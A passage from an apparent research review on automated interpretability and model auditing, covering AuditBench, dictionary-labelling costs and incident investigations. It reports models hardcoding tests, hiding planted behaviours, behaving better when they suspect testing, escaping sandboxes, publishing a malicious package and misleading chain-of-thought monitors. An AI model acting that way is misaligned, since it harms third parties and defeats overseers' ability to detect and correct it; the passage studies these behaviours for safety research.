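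The hardest step is turning evidence into the right hypothesis. When one model can't solve a programming problem, it hardcodes the test cases by writing code that returns the expected answers, and presents this as a solution. The SAE tool reported features such as "competitive programming problem input/output format specifications", which point to the right subject, but the agents followed up with general questions about puzzles and coding and failed to identify the behaviour. They could have tested for it directly by giving the model an impossible problem with its test cases and reading the code. A judge who knows about the hardcoding can easily recognise the SAE features as a clue, but the agent has to think of hardcoding among all the things that could be wrong with a model's code.

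More written evidence doesn't necessarily solve this. Another model becomes increasingly enthusiastic as a conversation goes on. Petri's summaries described this directly, but agents still mistook it for flattery.

### What access to internals adds

An agent that can talk to a model at length can observe any behaviour it manages to trigger, so the model's internals are most useful when they reveal a behaviour the agent wouldn't have thought to trigger. In one AuditBench model, for example, SAE features about AI governance and criticism of government led the agent to ask about particular laws, and it found that the model was biased against AI regulation. The agent succeeded in 8 of 16 investigations with SAE features, 14 with the activation oracle, and 1 with chat alone.

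Two sampling tools that used a helper model did slightly better on that model, with 15 successes each, without using its internals. Sheshadri and colleagues tuned their tools on 12 models, including this one, so these results may be higher than they would be on an unfamiliar model. None of the tools that use internals helped with another model, which praises only Anthropic's researchers. User sampling succeeded in 14 or 15 of 16 investigations of that model, because it wrote user messages in which the user claimed to work at Anthropic.

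The averages somewhat understate what internals can add. On the easiest group, the five tools raised success from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on average, but that includes honesty steering, which scored 11 points below chat alone. Leaving it out gives the other four an average of

$$\frac{5\times46.9-(40.2-11)}{4}\approx 51\%,$$

or about 11 points above chat. This is a real gain, but far less than the 86.6 per cent for text completion with a helper model.

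The benchmark also restricts how the agent can use the model's internals. The SAE, logit-lens and oracle tools return results only for 50 fixed, general prompts, not for prompts the agent writes. If a behaviour appears only when the model writes a reward function, the activations on a general prompt like "What is your goal?" may contain no sign of it. The agent can, however, give the sampling tools hints about what to try. A fairer comparison would let the agent find a suspicious reply and then inspect the activations behind it. It would also use a stronger agent than Haiku 4.5, since Sheshadri and colleagues expect tool design to matter less as agents improve.

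Bricken and colleagues' results are stronger evidence for using internals, since their investigator needed either interpretability or a search of the training data. However, the SAE in the original game had been trained on data that included the planted documents, which probably made it more likely to contain relevant features. In their replication, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues used a general-purpose SAE and still found a feature that activates where the model exploits a bias, whether by adding decimal places or by recommending a film. But the same feature activates on chemistry and other technical text in the original Llama. The researchers also knew about the biases when they looked, and they say they are unsure whether finding the feature would have helped an auditor. More recent evidence for using internals comes from natural language autoencoders, described in the previous section.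 Agents equipped with them investigated a deliberately misaligned model better than baseline agents did, and could succeed without its training data.

A commenter on the forum LessWrong sees the *AuditBench* results as evidence against looking for more methods that use a model's internals, but adds that researchers have explored few of the possible methods. This view seems fair for tools used the way AuditBench uses them. An auditor with a limited budget should probably start with many varied prompts, then examine the model's internals where the prompts find nothing or where a suspicious answer has several possible causes. If the training data are available, searching them is at least as promising.

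### Planted and natural behaviour

All these success rates come from planted behaviours, and natural ones could be harder to find. Sheshadri and colleagues cite earlier work showing that narrow training changes a small, interpretable part of a model's representations. A behaviour that emerged gradually throughout training might not leave such a clear trace. There would probably also be no documents describing it, so text completion and searches of the training data would lose much of their advantage.

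Natural behaviours could also be easier to find in some ways. A developer who doesn't know about a flaw hasn't trained the model to deny it, and a flaw that affects many users may appear in ordinary conversations. The AuditBench models were hard to audit partly because they were trained to deny their hidden behaviours, and a released model might never receive such training.

Results on real models are mixed. Anthropic reports that the red-teaming agent found behaviours the company later described in its assessment of Claude 4, including a tendency to drift into what it calls "spiritual bliss". According to Boyer, the investigator found that production models could generate harmful content, but missed subtler behaviours such as blackmail. These cases show that agents can find some natural behaviours, but they don't give a success rate, because nobody knows how many such behaviours the models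 had.

Even the ranking of tools may not hold for other models. Text completion with a helper model is excellent on the models trained on documents but almost useless on the hardest ones. Nobody knows which group a future model will resemble, so an auditor has reason to use several kinds of tool even if one performs best on average.

### What a clean audit shows

A clean audit lowers the probability that a model has a hidden behaviour, but how far depends on the audit's detection rate. Let $p$ be the probability of such a behaviour before the audit and $d$ the chance that the audit finds it if it exists. If the audit never raises false alarms, the probability after a clean result is

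$$\frac{p(1-d)}{1-pd}.$$

Suppose the probability $p$ that a model has a hidden behaviour is 10 per cent before an audit. With a detection rate of 87 per cent, about the best result on AuditBench's document-trained models, a clean audit reduces $p$ to 1.4 per cent. With 42 per cent, the result of Anthropic's pooled investigations, $p$ falls only to 6 per cent. With 22 per cent, the average over all tools on the hardest AuditBench models, it is still 8 per cent. A clean audit can therefore be strong evidence or almost none, depending on which test models the audited model resembles.

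AuditBench can't measure false alarms, because every model in it has a planted behaviour and the agent always makes ten guesses. If the agent made the same ten guesses about a harmless model, all ten would be wrong, but the benchmark doesn't test this. Running the agent on the unmodified Llama before relying on it would show what it reports when no behaviour has been planted.

In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), a person working with an auditing agent identified all three models that Anthropic researchers had trained to sabotage the company, and flagged neither of two benign ones. The researchers had not trained the saboteurs to conceal what they were doing, so the result is little evidence of how well such an audit would detect hidden aims. Three successes out of three are also statistically consistent with a true detection rate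 as low as 37 per cent.

An audit also covers only the situations tested. Boyer describes the red-teaming agent as making two attempts at each of 255 starting instructions, or 510 conversations. If a behaviour appears in one conversation in a thousand, the chance that none of the 510 contains it is $0.999^{510}\approx 60$ per cent. If it appears only for users the agent never imitates, more conversations of the same kind won't reveal it. The agent keeps the 60 most concerning conversations for review, so a reviewer may never see a subtle behaviour that did occur.

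A report that an audit found no hidden behaviour is much more useful if it states what the auditor tried and how often the same procedure gives the right answer on models whose behaviour is known. The auditor can measure this by testing the real model among copies, some with planted behaviours and some without, before being told which is which. If the audit misses half the planted behaviours, finding nothing in the real model is weak reassurance.

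## Working out what a run costs

Labelling a dictionary costs money at three points: running the subject model to collect activations, buying the tokens that the explainer and scorer use, and paying people to check some of the labels. For $N$ features,

$$\text{cost}=A+N\,(t_{\text{label}}+t_{\text{score}})\,p+N\,c\,m\,w .$$

$A$ is the cost of collecting activations, each $t$ is a number of tokens per feature, and $p$ is the price of a token. People check a share $c$ of the labels, taking $m$ hours per label at an hourly wage of $w$. Boggust and colleagues price input and output tokens separately for a closer estimate, since an output token from GPT-4o cost four times as much as an input token.

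Suppose a dictionary has 131,072 features, each takes 13,100 tokens to label and score, and a million tokens cost $0.50. The tokens then cost about $860. Collecting activations takes ten GPU-hours at $2 each, which adds $20. If a person checks 1 per cent of the labels, spending five minutes on each at $100 an hour, the checking costs about $10,900. The whole run then costs about $11,800. All of these inputs are assumptions.

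Paying people accounts for more than 90 per cent of this total, although they see only one label in a hundred. The token price barely affects the total. Chen gives a 2026 price of $0.042 per million tokens for a specialised scoring model, and the costs in *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate* (2026) work out at about $0.76 per million for a mix of GPT-5.2 and GPT-5 mini. Using the higher price raises the total only from $11,000 to $12,200.

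### What the checking buys

The next table varies the share of labels that people check and the error rate. It assumes that people recognise every wrong label they see and correct it at no extra cost.

| Share checked | Total cost | Margin on an estimated 30% error rate | Wrong labels left if 10% were wrong | Wrong labels left if 30% were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $2,000 | ±8 points | 13,100 | 39,300 |
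| 1% | $11,800 | ±2.5 points | 13,000 | 38,900 |
| 5% | $55,500 | ±1 point | 12,500 | 37,400 |
| 100% | $1.09 million | None | 0 | 0 |

Checking 131 randomly chosen labels is enough to distinguish a dictionary in which 10 per cent of the labels are wrong from one in which 30 per cent are. Beyond that, the money is usually better spent on checking the labels that someone is about to use.

If a fraction $e$ of those labels is wrong, each one that a person confirms costs

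$$\frac{\$0.007+\$8.33}{1-e},$$

where the first figure is the price of the label and the second is five minutes of a person's time. This comes to $9.30 when 10 per cent are wrong, $11.90 at 30 per cent and $41.70 at 80 per cent. Halving the token price would save less than two cents in any of these cases, so a better explainer is worth far more than a cheaper one.

Crowd workers can make checking cheaper. *Beyond Top Activations* (Oikarinen, 2026) calculates the cost per neuron by multiplying the number of inputs, the raters per input and the price per rating. With 20 inputs, three raters and an assumed five cents per rating, a neuron costs $3. Raters can judge whether a text matches a label, but they can't replace a researcher in deciding what experiment to run next.

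### From labels to findings

A label is useful only if it helps to answer a question. Let $F$ be the total cost of the labelled dictionary, $Q$ the number of questions that people use it for, $g$ the cost of following up each question, and $s$ the share of follow-ups that end in a correct answer. Then

$$\text{cost per finding}=\frac{F/Q+g}{s}.$$

In the example, $F$ is $11,800, or about nine cents per label. Suppose each follow-up takes a researcher two hours, costing $200, and half of them succeed. A finding then costs $24,000 if the dictionary is used for one question, $2,760 if it is used for ten, and $640 if it is used for a hundred. Even if the labels were free, a finding would cost at least $400.

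*Prune, Interpret, Evaluate* reports an average of 4,188 active feature occurrences per prompt in Llama-3.2-1B and 5,190 in Gemma-2-2B. Labelling and scoring one feature costs about $0.0235, so covering everything active on one prompt could cost about $98 for Llama and $122 for Gemma. The paper's method instead estimates which features matter to the output and labels at most 100 of them, which costs up to about $2.35.

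If all the labels already existed, the researcher would save the $98 but would still have to read them. Reading 4,188 labels at five seconds each takes almost six hours, or about $580 at the assumed wage. The researcher would also have to test whether the features that look relevant caused the answer.

A high-scoring label can also be wrong. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) shows eight features whose labels scored above 0.9, although none of the new texts written to activate these features succeeded. The test may be at fault for three of the eight, because the generated texts began with the words meant to activate the feature. Dividing the cost of a run by the number of high-scoring labels therefore underestimates the cost of a correct one.

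### Published prices

In July 2024, EleutherAI estimated that labelling and scoring 1.5 million GPT-2 features would cost $1,300 with Llama 3.1 or $8,500 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods. Most of the saving came from replacing simulation, the test that OpenAI used in 2023, with tests called detection and fuzzing. Simulating a feature on five excerpts took about 24,000 input tokens and 1,600 output tokens, while detection or fuzzing took 778 input tokens and 12 output tokens.

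EleutherAI's estimate of $8,500 for 1.5 million features with Claude seems to include very little scoring, because its separate prices for one label and one test on five excerpts add up to $8,900. Limiting a label's false alarms to about 1 per cent takes a test on roughly 330 inactive excerpts, as explained earlier, which would cost 66 times as much as the five-excerpt test. For the example dictionary, the larger test alone would cost about $1,100 at the GPT-4o mini prices in the same post and $22,000 at the Claude prices.

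Paulo and colleagues also found that scoring costs much more than labelling. They estimated that labelling a million features would cost $200, while scoring them on 100 excerpts each would cost $12,640 for fuzzing and detection together, using Llama 70B. The $200 looks too low. At the token price implied by their scoring figures, the 40 excerpts of 32 tokens used to label each feature would bring the total to at least $440, which is still far less than the cost of scoring. Caching 14,200 of the 19,600 input tokens for fuzzing would reduce the scoring cost, but their estimate doesn't account for this.

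Transluce spent more on each neuron and got more for the money, with 25 candidate labels for each end of the neuron's range. Choi and colleagues paid $15,951 to generate the candidates and $5,174 for 2,891 GPU-hours of simulation. Across 458,752 neurons, that comes to about $0.046 per neuron, or less than a tenth of a cent per candidate. The total leaves out the cost of training the specialised explainer and simulator. Choi and colleagues decided against scoring the winning labels on fresh text for all neurons, which would have taken 116 GPU-hours and, at the rate they paid for simulation, added about $210 to the $21,000 total.

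*Tracking Universal Features Through Fine-Tuning and Model Merging* (2024) gives a price for simulation with GPT-4 Turbo. The table compares the published figures per feature or neuron.

| Source | Year | What the price covers | Cost each |
|---|---|---|---|
| EleutherAI, estimate for earlier methods | 2024 | Label and simulation | $0.13 |
| *Tracking Universal Features Through Fine-Tuning and Model Merging* | 2024 | Label and simulation, GPT-4 Turbo | $0.11 |
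| EleutherAI | 2024 | Label and short test, Llama 3.1 | $0.0009 |
| EleutherAI | 2024 | Label and short test, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $0.006 |
| Choi and colleagues | 2024 | 50 candidates and simulation | $0.046 |
| *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* | 2025 | Label and scores, GPT-4.1 | $0.09 |
| Boggust and colleagues | 2025 | Label only, GPT-4o-mini or GPT-4o | $0.003 or $0.04 |
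| *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate* | 2026 | Label by GPT-5.2, scores by GPT-5 mini | $0.0235 |

These prices have not fallen steadily. The 2026 figure is about 27 times EleutherAI's figure for Llama, mainly because it covers about 17 times as many tokens. As tokens get cheaper, researchers can choose stronger models and longer tests, so a project may not spend less.

Scoring alone can now be very cheap. Chen used Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities for a fixed set of answers instead of writing text. At 640 tokens of text per feature, scoring 100,000 features would cost $7.43 by detection or $186 by simulation. Simulation costs more partly because Jev receives the scoring instructions again with every token it scores. This takes 69 input tokens per scored token with a two-level scale and 165 with a ten-level scale. Jev costs about an eighth as much per token as Paulo and colleagues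 assumed for Llama, but simulating the same amount of text costs a quarter as much with the two-level scale and over half as much with the ten-level scale.

A cheap test is poor value if its result doesn't depend on the label. Chen examined 1,001 fuzzing runs stored on Neuronpedia, in which language models had an average balanced accuracy of 0.838. A rule that ignored the label and checked only whether the middle token was marked averaged 0.979. Neuronpedia doesn't store the marks, so Chen reconstructed them from the code. When the marks on inactive examples were placed at random, the rule still averaged 0.880. The rule costs nothing to run, so researchers have no reason to omit it as a baseline.

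### Agents and activation-reading models

Marin-Llobet and Ferrando report a cost of $0.006 per feature with GPT-4o mini, so refining every label in the example dictionary would cost about $790. Parkhamchuk and Payne's Haiku agent cost $0.39 to $1.70 per feature, which would come to $51,000 to $223,000 for the whole dictionary. Sending it only the tenth of labels that fail an inexpensive test would cut this to $5,100 to $22,300.

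Open-ended studies cost far more per question. The two agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested each spent less than $1,500 on model use, but neither agent's paper was good enough to accept, so a cost per accepted finding can't be calculated. In the work by Bai and colleagues, human review of a study took 2.2 hours, or $220 at the assumed wage, so review may cost less than the run for open-ended studies.

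Training an activation-reading model takes fairly little GPU time. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* reports about 18 hours on one A100 for Qwen3-8B, compared with the 10 hours Karvonen and colleagues needed on the newer H100. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) trains a model to describe SAE features directly. Its largest runs, for a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model, took about two hours on four A100s, or around $14 at the GPU price Transluce paid in 2024. The paper trained each configuration only once, so measuring how much the results vary between runs would multiply that cost.

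GPU time doesn't include the work of adapting the code. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) describes training an oracle for Qwen3.6-27B, which took about 36 hours on one B200. Three-quarters of the model's layers that mix information between tokens use a newer design, and the existing code didn't train their weights. Another error shifted the window of collected activations by one position. An engineer had to find and fix both errors before the oracle worked properly, and the 36 hours don't include that work.

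Natural language autoencoders also cost a lot to run. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* gives an average of 130 tokens per description, so describing every position in a 2,000-token transcript means writing 260,000 tokens. The paper used 4.7 million descriptions to compare ways of choosing in advance which positions to describe. On three of four datasets, describing 5 per cent of positions retained 95.8 per cent of the success rate from describing them all. Success here means getting at least one description of the threat.

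The best way to choose positions was usually a simple classifier that uses only the structure of the chat, such as whether a token belongs to the user's message or the reply. It beat the best single signal from the model's computation in 12 of 14 comparisons, and it can rank positions without running the model. However, the datasets put each threat in a fixed part of the conversation, and the classifier learned from descriptions that a judge had marked as relevant. An auditor who doesn't know the threat therefore can't count on a twentyfold saving.

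### Three billion activations overnight

Collecting activations from small models takes little compute. Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* describes collecting them from Kimi K2 Thinking, an open model with a trillion parameters. To train an SAE on one layer, Goodfire needed activations from 3 billion tokens, while tens of millions can be enough for smaller models. At 100 tokens a second, a plausible speed for simple code, processing 3 billion tokens would take almost a year.

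Goodfire modified SGLang, an open-source program that runs large models efficiently. SGLang gets its speed by joining unrelated texts into one batch, cutting long texts into chunks and splitting the model across eight GPUs. All of this makes it hard to tell which activation belongs to which token. Goodfire's engineers took three main steps:

- They recorded the hidden state just after the GPUs had combined their partial results, so that no one had to reassemble it.
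- They copied each activation to a spare area of GPU memory and moved it to disk in the background, because waiting for the transfer would have stalled the model.
- They stored the origin of every token with its activation, then used this to separate the texts again.

Each group of eight GPUs processed 14,000 tokens a second, and ten groups finished in six hours. Goodfire estimates that a simpler approach on the same hardware would have taken closer to a week. The compressed activations filled about 33 terabytes.

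The run used 480 GPU-hours, which would cost $2,400 at an assumed $5 an hour. Goodfire doesn't say how long the engineering took. One engineer working for a month at $100 an hour would cost about $16,000, several times as much as the run. Later runs on the same model can reuse the code, but a new architecture may need further changes.

### Costs that have not fallen

Every new model needs its own dictionary. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) reports training one with 16 million features on 40 billion tokens of GPT-4 activations. Collecting that many activations from Kimi at Goodfire's speed would take about 6,400 GPU-hours, or $32,000 at the assumed price, before any dictionary training. It is also hard to tell how much extra spending improves a dictionary. In *Scaling Laws for Dictionary Learning*, Lindsey, Conerly and colleagues note that dictionary quality has no gold-standard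 measure, so they relied on the training loss.

Projects also use compute on runs that fail. *Context--Answer Metamodels* (2026), which trains models to forecast another model's activations, estimates about 400 GPU-hours for collecting activations and 610 for the rest of its main experiments. Preliminary, superseded and failed runs brought the total to about 1,300, so a budget covering only the main experiments would have been more than a fifth too low.

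Sharing can spread some of these costs. Neuronpedia's *fall update* adds hosted features for gpt-oss-20b and Llama 3.3 70B, using dictionaries that other people trained. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) trains one system to describe the activations of several models, to try to avoid starting again for each. Neither helps an outside researcher with a model whose developer offers only text through an API, because the researcher can't collect its activations.

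Scoring can also cost more when the scorer is a closed model, because the cheaper form of simulation needs the scorer's probabilities for tokens in the prompt, which providers of closed models generally don't supply. According to Paulo and colleagues, simulating 100,000 features with Claude 3.5 Sonnet would cost $31,500 with those probabilities and $219,100 without them.

An hour of human judgement costs about as much as before. Language models can take over some of the checking, but someone still has to measure how often they are wrong. If the wage and the time per label stay the same, free tokens would reduce the cost of the $11,800 example by only 7 per cent.

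### When a simpler method costs less

If someone already knows what to look for, such as whether a user is asking about drug doses, and has examples of it, a linear probe is often enough. Suppose a language model labels 1,000 example texts of 1,000 tokens each, and a person spends a minute checking each of 100 labels. At the prices assumed earlier, the labeling costs $0.50 and the checking costs $167. For a model of ordinary size, the forward passes and training the probe cost very little.

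On these figures, the $11,800 dictionary would have to replace about 70 probes to pay for itself, even if looking things up in it took no time. The dictionary is easier to justify when the questions are unknown in advance, because nobody can train a probe for a concept they haven't thought of.

Reading a model's transcripts is even cheaper if the question is about what the model does. A language model could read 10,000 transcripts of 2,000 tokens each for $10 at the assumed token price. If it flagged 100 for a person to read for five minutes each, the total would be about $840. A natural language autoencoder that described every position in those transcripts would write 2.6 billion tokens, which would cost $1,300 at the same price, and another model would then have to read the descriptions.

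Reading transcripts can't reveal something the model never writes down. On the native-language test described earlier, an autoencoder's descriptions did better than prompting Qwen3-8B with the essay. But prompting took almost no compute, whereas training the autoencoder in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* took a supervised stage and then 500 rounds of reinforcement learning with a batch size of 256. Prompting the model first shows whether there is anything left for the more compute-intensive method to find.

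## Using the results in release decisions and incident investigations

A developer about to release a model has to decide on the evidence it has by then. So does one that has just learned that its model broke into somebody else's servers. Interpretability results can be a routine part of such decisions only if four conditions hold:

1. The team fixes the procedure before it sees any results, so it can't keep changing the method until something turns up.
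2. Someone has measured how often the procedure misses a real problem and how often it reports one that isn't there.
3. The result arrives before the decision.
4. At least one possible result would change the decision.

The fourth condition depends on the second. Suppose a company puts the chance of a serious flaw at 10 per cent and would delay the release at 30 per cent. Let $d$ be the chance of an alarm on a flawed model and $f$ the chance of one on a sound model. By Bayes' rule, an alarm justifies a delay only if

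$$\frac{d}{f}\ \ge\ \frac{0.3/0.7}{0.1/0.9}\approx 3.9 .$$

If nobody has measured $d$ and $f$, the company can't tell whether an alarm should change its decision, and will probably do what it already intended.

### Checks before release

Anthropic's test of Claude Opus 4.6 for evaluation awareness, described earlier, meets more of these conditions than most. The researchers applied one counting rule to all the descriptions from their natural language autoencoder (NLA), had a rough estimate of the false alarm rate from ordinary traffic, and ran the test before release. The result could change how much a developer trusts a good score on another test, though by an unknown amount.

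An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in other languages, and Anthropic says that NLAs also helped its researchers find the training data that caused this. The error rate matters less here because the NLA only has to supply a lead, and a wrong lead just wastes some time. A person can check the lead by searching for the suspected documents, reading them, and seeing whether the behavior disappears when the model trains without them.

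Anthropic also reports that when Claude Mythos Preview cheated on a training task, NLAs showed that it was thinking about how to avoid detection. This claim is more serious. It is also harder to check, because the transcript shows the cheating but not an intention to hide it, and because these NLAs learned to write in the style of reported thoughts. Before retraining a model because of such a description, a developer should find out how often the same NLA describes concealment when the model does the task honestly.

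By November 2026, interpretability was one of several kinds of evidence Anthropic used to assess the models it released. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) covers the release of Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which are the same model with different safeguards. Anthropic assessed the risk of unsafe behaviour in high-stakes situations as low, based on monitoring during training, reviews of internal transcripts, external testing and interpretability research.

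The easiest of these results to use in a decision came from watching the model's behaviour. Anthropic ran more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, most of which a model could solve only by escaping. Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39 per cent of them, Mythos 5.1 in 21 per cent and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1 per cent. The standard error at the lowest rate is about 0.4 points, so chance can't explain the fall. Opus 5.5's rate was 3.3 per cent, and chance could easily explain the gap between it and Mythos 5.2.

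However, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 were also more likely than any other recent Claude model to express suspicion that they were being tested. Some of the fall in the escape rate might come from models behaving better when they recognise a test, and the rate alone can't separate this from a real improvement.

Steering could help to show whether a model behaves well only because it recognises that it is being tested. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025), by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, takes its motivating example from Anthropic, where Jack Lindsey's team steered Claude Sonnet 4.5 to suppress this recognition, known as evaluation awareness. In general, the researcher finds a direction in the model's hidden state that represents being tested, subtracts it and repeats the test. If the model misbehaves more than it does when random directions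 of the same size are subtracted, its original score probably overstated how well it behaves.

This method suits a release decision because its result is in the same units as the original test. A developer could commit in advance to releasing a model only if its escape rate stays below, say, 5 per cent under steering. The method's error rate is harder to establish, because subtracting a direction can damage a model in ways unrelated to tests, and the model may also detect a test through another representation.

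Without such a commitment, a developer can explain away almost any result. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complains that judgements of marginal risk under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling dangerous capabilities, are still "a function of vibes". He thinks that most of the decisions are good, but wants to know what higher score would have reached the next biology threshold. His complaint is about capability tests, which produce scores, and a paragraph from an NLA is even harder to compare with a threshold.

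*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) cites OpenAI's published finding that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers or acts, is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. The comparison concerns monitors that read this text. It doesn't test any method that reads activations, but it indicates how much a developer might need one.

### Reconstructing an incident

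In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into real systems during capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must retrieve a secret from a target machine. The prompts stated that Claude had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and Mythos 5 used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security vendor's live database.

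Language models did much of the searching for such cases. Anthropic's first report covered 141,006 evaluation runs and identified three incidents involving six runs. The search, which Anthropic calls agentic, missed a set of transcripts from runs with internet access. Anthropic found them in August while gathering material for METR, an outside evaluator, and they contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. This wider search found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe.

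Detecting four out of four incidents is statistically consistent with a detection rate as low as 47 per cent. Anthropic also knew about those incidents before it ran the wider search. Hiding a few altered copies of the incident transcripts among the others would give a better estimate of how often the search misses incidents.

Researchers chose the questions and the edits used to explain the models' actions, and language models did most of the repetitive work. This was closer to a fixed pipeline than to an agent running its own investigation, by the distinction made at the start. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes several methods, including the T-lens, which measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation that comes before a given word in a collection of text. The table shows the main results on whether Mythos 5 believed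 it was in a simulation.

| Method | Work done by language models | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the model's reasoning | Classified passages | It clearly treated new evidence as real in 1% of actions |
| Showing each tool output to a separate copy of Mythos 5 | Judged whether the output looked real | 79% looked real |
| Adding signs of a real system at one key step and rerunning from there | Simulated the tools and graded the outcome | Statements that the target may be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but actions outside the sandbox stayed near 45% |
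| T-lens | None | Words of doubt were elevated at 11.6% of positions where the model called its environment simulated, against 8.2% in a control |
| NLA | Wrote the descriptions | 44 of 234 actions that called the environment simulated had a description that called it real |

The results in the first three rows make a strong case and did not require access to the model's internals. Mythos 5 could recognise each piece of evidence when it saw it separately, but explained the evidence away in context. Stronger evidence changed what it wrote without changing its actions. Only an explicit statement that the host was on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by its original route.

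Anthropic puts the most trust in the model's reasoning and its answers to follow-up questions, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. Those methods have problems too. Mythos 5 admitted possible harm in 13 per cent of its ordinary answers, but in 27 per cent when the question described the answer as a private note that operators wouldn't read. People also couldn't check all of the LLM graders' classifications, so Anthropic trusts comparisons between conditions more than single percentages.

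Anthropic says the interpretability results are inconclusive on their own but weakly suggest that the model had doubts it didn't write down. The NLA count may be even weaker evidence than that. One description mentions "a real Stripe Checkout page", which could mean only that the payment page worked. The count would be stronger evidence if it were compared with a control in which the same NLA describes an exercise that really is simulated. Rare errors can also add up, as in the evaluation-awareness test. With 50 descriptions per action, a false signal in about one description in 240 would be enough to produce 19 per cent.

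The NLA's output also showed signs of rationalisation in 103 of 2,430 answers in which Mythos 5 called its actions harmless. Anthropic counted an answer only if at least three of five repeated NLA runs showed these signs, each on ten or more tokens. Repeating the runs guards against random invention, but a consistent misreading could still pass. Anthropic points out that Mythos 5 was writing an argument for continuing, so "building a justification" may simply describe the text.

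Anthropic did use a control for a second model, an internal research model that had attacked unrelated companies. Asked whether it would continue if it knew the target was real, this model said no in 225 of 300 answers but carried on with its task in 210 of those, usually by arguing that the targets were simulated. The NLA showed stable rationalisation in 10 of the 210, and in none of the answers where the model accepted that the targets were real and stopped. If those were only the 15 remaining answers, the control is too small to help. At the same underlying rate, the chance of finding no signal in 15 answers is

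$$\left(1-\tfrac{10}{210}\right)^{15}\approx 48\% .$$

### What the investigation changed

In July Anthropic called the incidents closer to operational failures, because Claude kept describing the internet as a simulation. In September it concluded that the models' reasoning was biased and that they had acted recklessly. It now says it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said. It credits the new diagnosis to closer reading, resampling and interpretability together, but the evidence in the first three rows of the table would probably have been enough to reach the same conclusion.

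The incidents also led Anthropic to add a cybersecurity exercise that mixes signs of simulation and reality and has no intended solution within its scope. Anthropic had never tried such an exercise before, and its pre-release audits had given no warning of misalignment this severe. Better tools for reading activations wouldn't have fixed this, because no test had put the model in a situation that would produce the relevant activations. In a simulated replication of the incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, while Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30 per cent of the time.

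The assessment appeared on 9 September, 41 days after the first disclosure. That is soon enough to change the tests for the next model but too late to contain an attack, which requires a monitor that works while the model is running. Anthropic reports that its new live monitors reliably catch these behaviours. Its offline monitors, which read chains of thought afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated.

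This failure is the best argument in the investigation for monitoring activations, because a monitor that didn't depend on the model's account of its situation might not have been misled in the same way. But the monitor would need a very low false-positive rate. If it wrongly flagged one transcript in a thousand, a search of 481 million would produce about 481,000 false alarms, while the four known incidents involved seven runs. Another model would have to review the flags, and its errors would matter too.

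Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate incident in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet during a test by the UK AI Security Institute. The institute had deliberately given it internet access, so a misconfiguration can't explain what happened. Applying the same NLA and T-lens procedure to both incidents, with the rules fixed beforehand, would show whether the signals depend on the model mistakenly believing that it is in a simulation.

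Anthropic says it is setting up a regular process for publishing findings about model behaviour, with criteria for what it reports and when. Its *Alignment* page lists another report, dated 9 October, on unintended actions in evaluations and internal use. Regular reporting makes it harder to leave out inconvenient cases, but it doesn't provide error rates for the methods behind the reports.

### Access for outside evaluators

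METR is also investigating the four incidents. Its agreement with Anthropic, initially for eight weeks, gives it transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and allows employees to share confidential information. With this access, METR can check whether Anthropic's searches missed anything. To check the NLA results as well, it would need the activations or the means to collect them.

METR, the UK AI Security Institute and Frontier Design tested the model behind Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 before its release. Mowshowitz's account shows how hard it can be to apply an outside result to a release decision. METR had estimated, for a different internal model, that AI was speeding up research at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 did not cross the relevant autonomy threshold. Mowshowitz thinks the two models are similar enough in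 ability that METR's estimate undermines Anthropic's confidence in that decision. A threshold stated in METR's units for a named model would have left less room for disagreement.

One proposal is to place evaluators inside the developer. *Some Focus Areas for Embedded Evaluations and How to Approach Them*, which Transluce published on 16 September 2026, discusses this approach. Embedded evaluators studying a model's internals could use activations that no public interface provides. They could also see whether a team chose its procedure before or after looking at the results, which is almost impossible to establish from a finished report. Embedding evaluators would not by itself meet the fourth condition, since a developer can give them full access and still ignore their findings.

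### What automation should be for

Laboratories can now do far more interpretability work than they could in 2023, but they disagree about what to focus on. In 2025, Google DeepMind's team moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to what Nanda and colleagues call pragmatic interpretability: working directly on problems that matter for making advanced AI go well and where the team has a comparative advantage, and measuring progress empirically. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda recommends using today's models for proxy tasks, which are testable stand-ins for the problems researchers expect later.

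A proxy task can show that a method doesn't work, which is especially useful in a field where a label can score well for years without helping anyone. The team's own updates include negative results for SAEs on practical tasks. On this view, researchers should judge an interpretability agent by whether its finding solves the problem, and a simple probe that solves it equally well is just as good.

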